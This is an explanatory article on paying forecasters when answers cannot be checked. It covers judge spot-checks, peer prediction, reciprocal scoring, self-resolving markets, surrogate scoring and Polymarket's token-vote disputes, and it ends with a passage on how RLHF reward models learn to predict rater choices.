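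Forecasters predicted the probability Van Nostrand would assign to each of ten claims after researching it for about 45 minutes. They gave each prediction as a probability distribution instead of a single number. Van Nostrand then spent a total of six hours researching eight of the claims, chosen at random.

One group was made up of 19 people interested in forecasting, many of them recruited through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. Their combined forecast had an average log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. A later group of paid online workers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates also scored about −4.

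The gap between the groups may not be due to skill alone. The online workers spent less effort, and nobody had told them who the judge was, so they couldn't study Van Nostrand's earlier work. Predictions of the judge's judgments were also poor in two smaller trial runs, which had about a tenth of the forecasting effort.

The organisers compared the value of the forecasts with their cost, expressing both as shares of Van Nostrand's. They measured value as the reduction in uncertainty, giving more weight to important claims. The 19 forecasters had a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 72%. They cost 20% more than Van Nostrand, which implies that they provided about 86% as much value. For the online workers the ratio was negative, so using their forecasts would have been worse than keeping the three-minute estimates.

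A client who wanted only these answers would therefore have done better to ask Van Nostrand directly. The organisers described the result as an existence proof and noted that a method with 10% of the quality at 1% of the cost could still be worthwhile. The experiment could probably have cost less, since most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, although the first forecaster was often one of the best. But Van Nostrand judged eight claims out of ten, so the experiment is weak evidence about a scheme where the judge answers one question in a hundred.

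The most serious weakness is that the judge read the forecasters' comments, which contained sources and arguments, after the organisers had removed predictions and opinions. Forecasters could therefore improve their scores by finding a source that would persuade the judge. Van Nostrand later saw the full forecasts and changed no answers, so the predictions probably had little influence. But by then the answers already reflected the forecasters' sources. The organisers acknowledged the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy and considered repeating the test without comments, on questions with known answers.

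They also had no ground truth. Their calculation of value treated the average of Van Nostrand's final estimate as the true answer, so a forecaster who shared Van Nostrand's mistakes would score better than one who avoided them. A reader of the post suggested that this might have helped the 19 forecasters, who came from the same community as Van Nostrand and might share habits of thought such as a readiness to doubt conventional wisdom. The reader guessed that the effect was small, but nobody has measured it. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later, with consistent results. These results are good evidence that the verdicts contained little noise, but they don't rule out bias.

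A good average score can also hide the errors that matter most. The organisers imagined a crowd predicting which startups an investor will back. If the investor turns down 99 out of 100, a crowd that always predicts "no" will be right 99% of the time and miss the one company that makes the money.

### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros tried Buterin's version in March 2026, with its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, as the judge of 16 films. Lesaege knows better than anyone how much he enjoyed a film, so his verdict is about as close to quality as a verdict can be. Any error came almost entirely from the forecasters.

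Over about four weeks, 113 people traded on the percentile score that Lesaege would give each film. A score of 65 meant he liked the film more than 65% of those he had rated. He then watched the three films with the highest market estimates, one picked at random from the other 13, and one of his own choice. Bets on the remaining 11 paid out at a neutral value.

| Film | Why Lesaege watched it | His score | Market | Criticker | ChatGPT without his history | ChatGPT with his history |
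|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Market's top three | 27 | 71 | 79 | 90 | 30 |
| *Alien* | Market's top three | 23 | 70 | 86 | 88 | 55 |
| *Bacurau* | Market's top three | 30 | 67 | 62 | 83 | 55 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random | 37 | 54 | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| *Demolition Man* | His choice | 76 | 61 | 46 | 69 | 61 |

Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports an average error of 32 points for the market and 38 for Criticker, a general film-rating site where Lesaege also records his scores. With only public information, ChatGPT was off by about 42 points over three runs. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, with a memory of his preferences and past ratings, was off by 19. Kleros took the market's lead over Criticker as a sign that traders had learnt something about Lesaege's taste.

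But a forecaster who knew nothing about Lesaege or the films could have guessed 50, the middle of the scale, every time. The errors would have been 23, 27, 20, 13 and 26 points, an average of about 22, which is ten points lower than the market's average error. The market's estimates were on average 15 points from 50, while Criticker's were 21 points away, so the market may have beaten Criticker because its estimates were less extreme.

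The market did no better at ranking the films. Its three favourites got Lesaege's three lowest scores. Its ranking was off by an average of 2.4 places per film, the worst possible result for five films. A random order would average 1.6. Criticker and ChatGPT without the history were also off by 2.4, while ChatGPT with the history was off by 0.6. Five films is a very small sample, though, and a random order would put the market's three favourites at the bottom one time in ten.

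Lesaege offered two reasons for the high estimates. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, and more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy. He therefore tends to like the films he has rated more than an ordinary film, which would score below 50 against them.

There is also a selection effect, which Kleros doesn't discuss. The films with the highest estimates tend to be the ones that traders have overrated, just as the answer with the best verdict out of ten tends to be worse than its verdict suggests. The three favourites scored about 43 points below their estimates on average, while the random film scored 17 below. If Lesaege's reasons explained the whole shortfall, the random film should have fallen about as far below its estimate as the favourites did.

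Selection can't explain the whole 43-point shortfall either. The favourites' estimates averaged 69. If those estimates had been worthless, the favourites would have been three ordinary films. If Lesaege's reasons were wrong, ordinary films would average 50, and selection alone would account for about 19 points. If ordinary films instead average 37, like the random film, the two explanations together account for 32 points. One film is weak evidence for that average, but both causes probably contributed. The rest could be chance, or traders may have relied too much on the general acclaim for *12 Angry Men* and *Alien*.

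The way films were chosen also weakened traders' incentives. A trader who knew that Lesaege would love a film with an estimate of 40 could profit only if Lesaege watched it. Unless the price rose a long way, that would happen only if the film was picked in the random draw, a one in 13 chance, or if Lesaege chose it himself. Kleros has announced a second round in which Lesaege picks the candidate films. This should raise his scores across the list, but if he again watches the films with the highest estimates, those estimates will probably still be too high. Watching only randomly chosen films would be a cleaner test.

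The success of the chatbot with access to Lesaege's history fits Buterin's expectation that AI will do much of this forecasting. A skilled human trader won't spend days on a question to make a few hundred dollars. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), Buterin predicts that AI traders could make even markets with $10 of trading reasonably informative. The film trial suggests that access to the judge's past verdicts may matter more than the number of traders.

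Some of these forecasts already help allocate money. Kleros describes a $350,000 funding round for open-source software in which people build models to predict how valuable expert judges would find each project. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a proposal by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, would have AI models predict which social media posts will receive a community note, a correction written by users. Human reviewers would first see the posts most likely to need one, and a leaderboard would rank the models by accuracy. The proposal defines an aligned AI as the one that agrees best with human spot checks, so a model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken reviewer would count as less aligned.

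### Forecasting expert panels

Judging is much more expensive in the UK government's periodic assessment of university research. In the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, expert panels graded research on a scale of up to four stars. Estimates of the cost range from almost £60 million to £250 million. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran a market on the results of 33 chemistry departments shortly before they came out. Sixteen researchers and PhD students each had the equivalent of £30 to bet on the departments' average grades.

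The market's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual grades. The same people had answered a survey before trading, and their average answers had a higher correlation, at 0.80. The departments' results in the previous assessment, from 2008, had the highest, at 0.84. The three were about equally good at ranking the departments, with rank correlations of 0.83 for the market, 0.80 for the survey and 0.79 for the 2008 results. Anyone could have ranked the departments almost as well as the market by looking up the 2008 results for free.

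The market had smaller errors than the survey, but this was partly luck. Its software started every department at a predicted grade of 2.75, which was fairly close to the actual grade for many of the weaker ones. Trading then moved some of these predictions very little. More than half the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none.

Old grades may predict new ones because good departments stay good, or because reputations last and influence the panels. The study can't separate these explanations because its only measure of research quality was the panels' grades. The grades also seem to have depended on which staff universities chose to submit. Departments that submitted a smaller share of their eligible staff tended to do better than the survey had predicted. To forecast the grades well, a trader had to consider how selective each department would be as well as how good its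 research was.

Munafo and colleagues considered a system where panels assess a random subset of departments and a market helps to grade the rest. They decided against recommending that markets replace panels, because universities were unlikely to accept funding based on a prediction. The market forecast 2.85 for Liverpool, level with Birmingham and York, but the panel gave it 3.50, second only to Cambridge. Random checks encourage honest forecasts and show the average size of the errors, but they don't correct a wrong forecast for a department that no panel examines.

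Forecasting the panel's grades is more clearly useful to a university preparing its submission, because its funding depends on those grades even where it thinks the panel is wrong. Thompson, Dreber and colleagues (2022), in *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality*, tested whether markets could help universities choose which research to submit.

### When a good forecaster disagrees with the judge

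Someone might predict a judge's conclusions accurately and still think some of them are mistaken. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* argues that the judge should listen carefully to such a person, because someone who seems to understand the judge's reasoning but rejects it probably knows something the judge doesn't.

If someone can accurately predict a judge's answers, that rules out one common reason for disagreement, that they haven't understood the judge's position. But it doesn't show who is right. A junior accountant may correctly predict that an auditor will approve a set of accounts, and disagree because of a missing invoice that the auditor hasn't noticed. A student who rejects the theory of evolution may predict exactly which answers a biology examiner will mark as correct. Both understand the judge, but only the accountant has evidence that should change the judge's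 mind. A reader of the post similarly objected that people often hold beliefs out of group loyalty or bias and can still predict what others think.

The payment scheme gives forecasters little reason to reveal such disagreements. If the accountant expects the auditor to miss the invoice, the accountant still earns the most by forecasting "approve". Another reader noted that an employer who pays for good research can reward an employee for pointing out the employer's bias, but a scheme that pays only for predicting the employer's conclusions can't.

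As a remedy, the organisers proposed asking forecasters for two answers, what the judge will say and what they themselves believe, and giving more weight to those who predict the judge well but disagree. The judge should at least ask these forecasters for their reasons, since a reason such as a missing invoice is easy to check. How much weight their unexplained opinions deserve depends on their record on questions where the facts later came out. If a forecaster had disagreed with the judge on 40 such questions and been right on 30 of them, the judge would have good reason to defer on the next question of the same kind. Without such a record, extra weight for disagreement would reward forecasters for inventing it, because the judge's verdict can be used to score only the first answer.

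## Paying forecasters to agree with one another

A judge who studies a few of the questions can keep forecasters honest about all of them, but some questions have no suitable judge. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) gives the example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US presidential election if Russia hadn't interfered. Nobody can rerun the election, so nobody can settle a bet on this question based on the facts. People will eventually learn the answers to questions about the year 2100, but too late to pay today's forecasters.

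Questions about policy are often counterfactual too. In 2020, governments wanted to know how many COVID-19 deaths a mask mandate would prevent. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore expect more deaths if the government imposes a mandate than if it doesn't. To isolate the mandate's effect, forecasters have to compare deaths with and without a mandate that starts immediately, keeping everything else the same, and only one of those two cases will ever happen.

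An organiser with no facts or judge to check forecasts against can still compare forecasters with one another. The difficulty is making sure they agree because they all looked for the truth, rather than because they all settled on an easier answer.

### Scoring an answer against a peer's

Suppose several people separately read the same historical claim, and each reports whether they found it true or false. About 80% of such claims are true, and each reader judges correctly 70% of the time. The simplest scheme pays two readers when their reports match. But a reader who finds the claim false should still think it 63% likely to be true, because most claims are. The other reader therefore has a 55% chance of finding it true. So the first reader is more likely to be paid for reporting "true", and the organiser doesn't learn that this reader found the claim false.

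*Peer prediction*, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, removes this temptation by treating each report as a forecast of the other reader's report. An organiser who knows the odds can work out that a reader who found the claim true should expect the other to say "true" with 66% probability, and a reader who found it false should expect 55%. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to pay each reader as if they had forecast the probability that matches their report. With Brier payments out of 100, a reader who found the claim false expects to earn 75.3 by saying so and 74.1 by saying "true", as long as the other reader is honest.

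If the other reader always says "true", saying "true" pays 88.5 and saying "false" pays 80.0, whatever the first reader found. So it is also an equilibrium for everybody to say "true" without reading anything. This equilibrium pays 88.5 for no work, while honest readers earn an average of 76.7.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite experiments on peer prediction in which participants reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one. They add that under some newer schemes no equilibrium pays more than the truthful one, but at least one other still pays the same.

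Peer prediction in its original form also requires the organiser to know the odds. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each reader a second question: what share of readers will give each answer? A reader's answer then earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and readers earn a separate payment for predicting the shares well. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

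In the example, readers who found the claim true predict that 34% will say "false", and readers who found it false predict 45%. With very many readers, if the claim is false, 70% say "false" but the average prediction is only 41%, so saying "false" earns 0.53 and saying "true" loses 0.66. If the claim is true, 30% say "false" and the average prediction is 37%, so saying "false" loses 0.20 and saying "true" earns 0.11. A reader who found the claim false thinks there is a 37% chance that it is false. This reader expects to gain 0.07 by honestly saying "false" and to lose 0.17 by saying "true", despite thinking the claim is probably true.

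*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) notes that the second question is extra work for the readers. But the answers can also help the organiser identify the correct answer. The calculation still assumes that the other readers are honest.

### Two groups that predict each other

In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person's payment depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median forecast. Recruiting people with strong records gives each group a reason to expect honesty from the other. If forecasters expect the other group to be accurate, they can match it best by being accurate themselves.

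Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of these answers is an equilibrium if everyone gives it. The proposed remedy requires Bob and Charlie to know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and to believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number. The three can then win only by all answering 500 million.

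This protection is weaker than it looks. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob can't win by working hard, so both might still say 0 and win nothing. In practice, the method pays forecasters for being close to their group's median, so most of each group has to be conscientious. If one member of a group of twelve says 500 million and the other eleven say 0, the median is still 0.

In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues asked online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Everyone could win one of a few $100 prizes, but the terms differed by group. A separate panel of 17 "superforecasters",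 people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments, answered the same questions.

| Group | People | What won a prize | Error of best estimate | Error of full range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
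| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. For best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both clearly beat the random draw. For the full range of possible outcomes, which participants gave as five percentiles, ordinary scoring was slightly but significantly better. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of 0.1 in the best estimates, which is roughly half the benefit of paying for accuracy at all.

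The superforecasters in this study were competing for payment based on the actual outcomes, and the participants were predicting those superforecasters' forecasts. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people work as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict the outcomes themselves, but it didn't test what happens when each side's payment depends only on the other's forecasts.

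In the second study, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters spent two weeks in August 2020 estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of eleven policies and two combinations. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their median forecasts. Combined, the two teams expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together to have the largest effect, preventing about 48,000 deaths that year. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none before 2021.

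Agreement between teams that can't communicate rules out a good deal of individual noise. But both teams read the same news and epidemiological models, so they would have shared any errors in them. The baseline forecasts, unlike the estimates of policy effects, can be checked against what happened, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. That was already above the median 95th-percentile forecast of 300,000, a level the forecasters were supposed to think deaths had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

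Other forecasts made at that time were also too low, so the payment scheme may not have caused the error. A forecast can also be wrong about the total but right about which policies help most, and Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of policies with later research. The ranking agreed with a study of 114 areas of Europe by Sharma and colleagues, which found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. The forecasters also thought the stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. This comparison is hard to interpret because the order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones.

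### Does agreement punish people who know more?

Scott Alexander, who had heard about the idea but hadn't seen the study, raised two problems in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021). The first is that teams might all choose an answer unrelated to the question, such as 1,000 because it is a round number. Alexander suggested mixing in an independent expert's guess to prevent this. The second is that the method penalises anyone who is better informed than the group. Somebody who overhears Vladimir Putin planning a nuclear war for tomorrow could make a fortune in an ordinary prediction market, but would do best to ignore the information when the prize is for matching people who haven't heard it.

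The size of this effect depends on how likely the others are to know. Suppose the eavesdropper's own probability of war rises from 1% to 60%, and they think there is a 10% chance that the other group's forecast will also be 60% and a 90% chance that it will stay at 1%. If payments fall with the square of the distance between the two forecasts, the eavesdropper's best report is the weighted average of what the other group might say, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%, which loses almost all the information they overheard.

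Karger and colleagues anticipated this and propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found the article should use it. This works well for information anyone could look up, provided whoever finds it can persuade their team. It doesn't help with an overheard conversation, which nobody on the other team could discover.

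New arguments fall somewhere in between. A forecaster who thinks of one may not know whether anybody else will, and has to discount it accordingly.

The two studies provide some evidence on how much this matters. If reciprocal scoring held back the best-informed people, its most accurate forecasters should have done worse than the most accurate under ordinary scoring. In the first study, the two groups were about equally accurate, from their worst forecasters to their best. But participants had only about five minutes per question to consult public sources, so few of them could have known anything that the superforecasters didn't.

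After the second study, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Three of the 19 gave Alexander's reason, that they might have information the other team lacked. Seven said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. On this evidence, copying the crowd was more common than hiding private information, although the survey was small and relied on forecasters admitting what they did.

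Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which honest reporting is best. As in the Morris–Shin model, forecasters want to be close both to the truth and to one another, but here each has only private evidence, which is also their best guide to what others will say. If they also had public information, they would give it too much weight, as Morris and Shin showed. Forecasters had a great deal of public information in August 2020, so the model can't show that their reports were honest.

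### A market that pays out on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, deal with private information by letting later forecasters see it. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give a probability that the answer to a question is yes. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome, so no one needs to know the true answer.

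Someone who moves the forecast from p to q, when the last forecast turns out to be r, receives

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.24 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. A forecaster who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

The formula pays most when q equals r. Forecasters don't know r in advance, so they do best by reporting the value they expect it to have. If everyone is honest, the last forecaster will know everything an earlier one knew and more. The extra evidence could move the forecast up or down, but nobody can predict which. The earlier forecaster should therefore expect r to equal their own current belief, and does best by reporting that belief.

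An early forecaster might still be tempted to exaggerate in the hope of making the last forecast more extreme. Later forecasters learn from the forecasts they see, and the formula pays more when two forecasters are both confident than when they are both unsure.

To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues don't use the formula for the last k forecasters, who receive a flat fee instead. Everybody else has at least k people between their forecast and the one that determines their payment, counting the last forecaster. If these people bring independent evidence, it swamps the effect of any exaggeration. The gap between a forecaster's true belief and the last forecast they can expect is at most

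¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and δ measures how well the evidence distinguishes yes from no. For readers who judge a claim correctly 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.917. Guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point then takes 45 later readers, or 11 if readers are right 90% of the time.

Honesty can become strictly the best choice with fewer later readers than this. When readers are right 70% of the time, a second formula in the paper puts the number at six. So few are needed because the only believable lie is to report the opposite finding, which is a large and costly lie. When evidence comes in finer grades, forecasters can tell smaller lies, and the market needs more people to deter them.

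Random closing keeps forecasters from knowing whether they are among the last k. If the organiser wants about 55 forecasters paid by the formula and 45 by flat fee, the chance of closing after each forecast should be 1 in 100. Each person then has a 36% chance of getting the flat fee, whatever they forecast.

This design gives Alexander's eavesdropper a reason to speak. Moving the forecast from 1% to 60% earns 2.09 if later forecasters believe it and the last forecast is 60%, but loses 0.86 if they ignore it and the forecast returns to 1%. In the model, later forecasters believe it because everybody knows that everybody else is rational, honest and starting from the same assumptions. In a real market, where no outcome will ever prove the eavesdropper right, they might take a sudden jump for a mistake or an attempt at manipulation.

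Uninformative equilibria still exist, but they are less attractive than under simple peer prediction. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the previous one, so the payment is zero. Honest forecasters can expect to earn more.

The assumption that later forecasters know more is harder to guarantee. They see more forecasts, but this helps only if each forecast reflects fresh evidence. If a hundred people have all read the same flawed report, the last one knows little more than the first, and the market will base its payments on the report's error. The proof also assumes that forecasters don't mind risk and that their evidence is always at least slightly informative. Srinivasan and colleagues had no experimental results and called for tests of the market.

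### Do traders take the question at face value?

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had already tested a simpler version, in which participants trade freely and the market pays out according to its own price at an unannounced closing time. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, is sceptical of such markets because they amount to a bubble with no fundamental value. It mentions a 2019 market that correctly predicted 75% of the results of attempts to repeat published studies. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid traders according to final prices. But the traders had expected payment to depend on the results, so the market's accuracy isn't evidence for self-resolution.

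Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams are more hopeful. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can all be sure of noticing, so they may answer it at face value and expect others to do the same.

Their experiment had six participants and ten rounds. In each round, an urn held an unknown share of black balls, and participants saw five random draws from it, one a minute. Three people traded on that share in an ordinary market, which paid out according to the true share. The other three saw the same draws but traded in a market that paid out according to its own closing price.

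The self-resolving markets had a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from the ninth round, when the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small to test for differences, and present it as a demonstration that the two kinds of market can behave alike.

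The instructions may have helped. They came close to telling participants to take the question at face value, by saying that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the probability in light of the draws. A larger problem is that the experiment didn't test manipulation, since participants had no reason to want a particular answer. Someone with a stake in a policy might pay to push its price up, and in a self-resolving market a trader who bets against the distortion can't count on being paid for being right about the facts.

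A second study, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), again compared otherwise identical markets. Prices in matched pairs moved together much more closely than prices in randomly paired markets, and Ahlstrom-Vij describes the average accuracies as "practically equivalent". These results are more encouraging than those from the laboratory share markets where only speculators traded and prices strayed far from the value of the dividends. One possible reason is that traders in the urn markets faced a direct question about a fact, while buyers of a share think about its resale price.

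### Correcting for the crowd's mistakes

Forecasters who answer many similar questions leave a record that an organiser can use to estimate how often they are wrong. *Surrogate scoring rules* use this estimate to correct each forecaster's score. The organiser first constructs a stand-in for the true answer from other people's forecasts. The stand-in says no when the truth is yes with probability e₁, and yes when the truth is no with probability e₀. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the ordinary scores for a forecast q when the truth is yes and no, the corrected scores are

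[(1 − e₀) × S(q, 1) − e₁ × S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the stand-in says yes, and

[(1 − e₁) × S(q, 0) − e₀ × S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if it says no.

Suppose both error rates are 20% and someone forecasts 90%. Under a Brier score of 1 − (q − y)², the forecast would score 0.99 if the truth is yes and 0.19 if it is no. The corrected scores are 1.257 if the stand-in is yes and −0.077 if it is no. When the truth is yes, the stand-in is also yes 80% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99, the same as scoring against the truth. The same calculation gives 0.19 when the truth is no. The correction exaggerates rewards and penalties by just enough to offset the stand-in's errors. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes both surrogate scoring and *proxy scoring*, which skips the correction. Proxy scoring compares each forecast directly with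 a stand-in, such as the average forecast moved closer to 0% or 100%, and relies on that stand-in being an unbiased estimate of the true probability.

Surrogate scores are right on average but noisier than ordinary ones. As the error rates approach 50%, the denominator approaches zero and individual scores vary widely. The organiser therefore needs many questions as well as a crowd that is better than chance.

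The organiser can estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree. If yes and no are equally easy to get wrong, two people who are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Two people who are each wrong 80% of the time would agree equally often, so an organiser who sees 68% agreement can only narrow the error rate to 20% or 80%. Liu, Wang and Chen therefore require the organiser to know whether yes or no is the more common answer, which distinguishes honest forecasters from a crowd that has reversed every answer.

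Estimating people's error rates from how often they agree works only if their errors are independent. Suppose two people rely on the same bad source for 10% of the questions and get all of those wrong, while making independent errors on 20% of the rest. They will agree on 71% of questions, which suggests an error rate of 17%, but their true error rate is 28%. Shared errors also make raters look more accurate when a company checks them against one another. Liu and colleagues say that when forecasters have side information they can use to coordinate, no scheme that lacks the true answers can guarantee honest forecasts.

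If the conditions hold, the method has a stronger guarantee than peer prediction. Honest reporting is a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, provided each person uses the same strategy on every question. Honesty is strictly better than any other strategy when the others' average forecast carries some information about the truth. If the answers contain no information at all, the organiser still can't learn anything from them.

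The main test uses 14 sets of real people's forecasts on questions whose answers later became known. Researchers can calculate surrogate scores without the answers, then compare them with the true scores. Liu and colleagues report that surrogate scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that don't use the answers.

This test shows that the formula can pick out good forecasters from a crowd. It is weaker evidence about whether the formula makes people honest, because the researchers applied it to existing forecasts rather than to forecasts from people who knew their pay depended on it. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that the surrogate-scoring experiments offered no way to choose the measure of forecast quality that suits a particular organiser.

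The lack of answers also makes the method hard to check where people need it most. *Replication Markets* (2020) collected forecasts of whether scientific results would replicate and used surrogate scores to give better forecasters more weight. The researchers compared the weighted forecasts with market prices but couldn't confirm that they had found the best experts.

### When token holders decide what happened

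The betting website Polymarket settles disputes by paying people to match one another, as in the simplest scheme for the two readers. The disputes are usually about events that have already happened. If one goes to a vote, holders of the UMA token decide the outcome, and those who vote with the majority gain tokens at the expense of those who don't.

Suppose a voter gains 1 for voting with the majority and loses 1 for voting against it. The voter is 95% sure that an event took place but thinks there is a 60% chance that most votes will be "No". Voting "No" earns 0.2 on average and voting "Yes" loses 0.2, so the voter can expect to earn more by voting for the answer they believe is false.

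This conflict shouldn't arise in most cases, because the evidence is usually public and the true answer is the easiest one for strangers to agree on. The risk is greater when a few people hold many tokens and can also bet on the outcome. A holder who will win $1 million from a ruling of "No" won't worry about losing $10,000 for being in the minority. If small holders expect this person to swing the vote, the reward for agreement gives them a reason to vote the same way.

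A ruling that looks wrong doesn't prove that voters were insincere, because the market's wording may be at fault. In the 2025 dispute over DOGE's cuts to diversity contracts, the rules pointed to a website whose figure was wrong, so voters on both sides could have studied the same evidence and voted sincerely. The market's author could have avoided the problem by saying what to do if the website was wrong.

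The 2026 dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, where the market settled on "No" despite the company's filing, is closer to a ruling against the evidence. If the rules depended only on when the sale took place, as Protos' account suggests, the ruling was wrong. If they also required public confirmation by the deadline, as Polymarket maintained, "No" was correct, but the rules should have said so clearly. One more sentence could have settled the question in advance. Both sides agreed that the sale had happened and disagreed about which evidence counted, so the case doesn't show that voters knowingly rejected the facts.

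Stopping holders from voting against clear evidence under clear rules requires changing who votes or how voters are paid, because better wording can't prevent it. A platform could bar people from voting on markets where they have bets, although anonymous accounts would make the ban hard to enforce. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal by Freeman and colleagues to pay the people who settle a market through peer prediction instead of simple matching. This would reduce the pressure on a voter to abandon an honest minority view, but a holder with $1 million at stake would still have little reason to care about the payment.

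## Reward models: software that predicts rater approval

A company that trains a chatbot on people's judgments needs far more judgments than it can pay people to make, so it trains a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several answers and to filter training data.

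### From choices to scores

The developer collects prompts, such as questions from users, and gets two answers to each. A rater reads both and picks one. The developer then takes an existing language model, alters it so that it outputs a single number for each answer, and trains it on the raters' choices. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the model's prediction is

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

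This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each score equal to the natural logarithm of an answer's strength. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

loss = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Both scores move by 0.31 times the step size if the rater picks A, and by 0.69 times the step size if the rater picks B. With a step size of 1 and a rater who picks A, the scores become 1.51 and 0.09, the predicted chance of A rises to 81%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

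Training a real reward model on one pair of answers changes the model's internal settings, so the scores of similar answers change too. This lets the model score answers that no rater has seen, but the model can also learn a rule that the raters weren't following.

The loss is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the rater's choice, not to whether the answer is correct. Suppose answer A contains a mistake, answer B is correct, and 70% of raters miss the mistake and pick A. The model reaches the lowest possible average loss, 0.61, by scoring A 0.85 higher than B. A model that scored B 0.85 higher than A would have an average loss of 0.95, and further training would raise A's score relative to B's.

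A reward model predicts which answer a rater will prefer, but its output is easily mistaken for a measure of quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the output as the probability that an answer is "of high quality", then explains that this means the answer was the one chosen from a pair. The rater can also be a language model. One of the two data sets that Malik and colleagues used to train reward models contains 270,000 comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

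### How well the scores predict raters

LM Arena runs a public website where visitors vote on AI answers, and it has trained a proprietary reward model on more than five million human choices. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with a public one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on pairs of answers where a person had picked a clear winner, so guessing would be right half the time.

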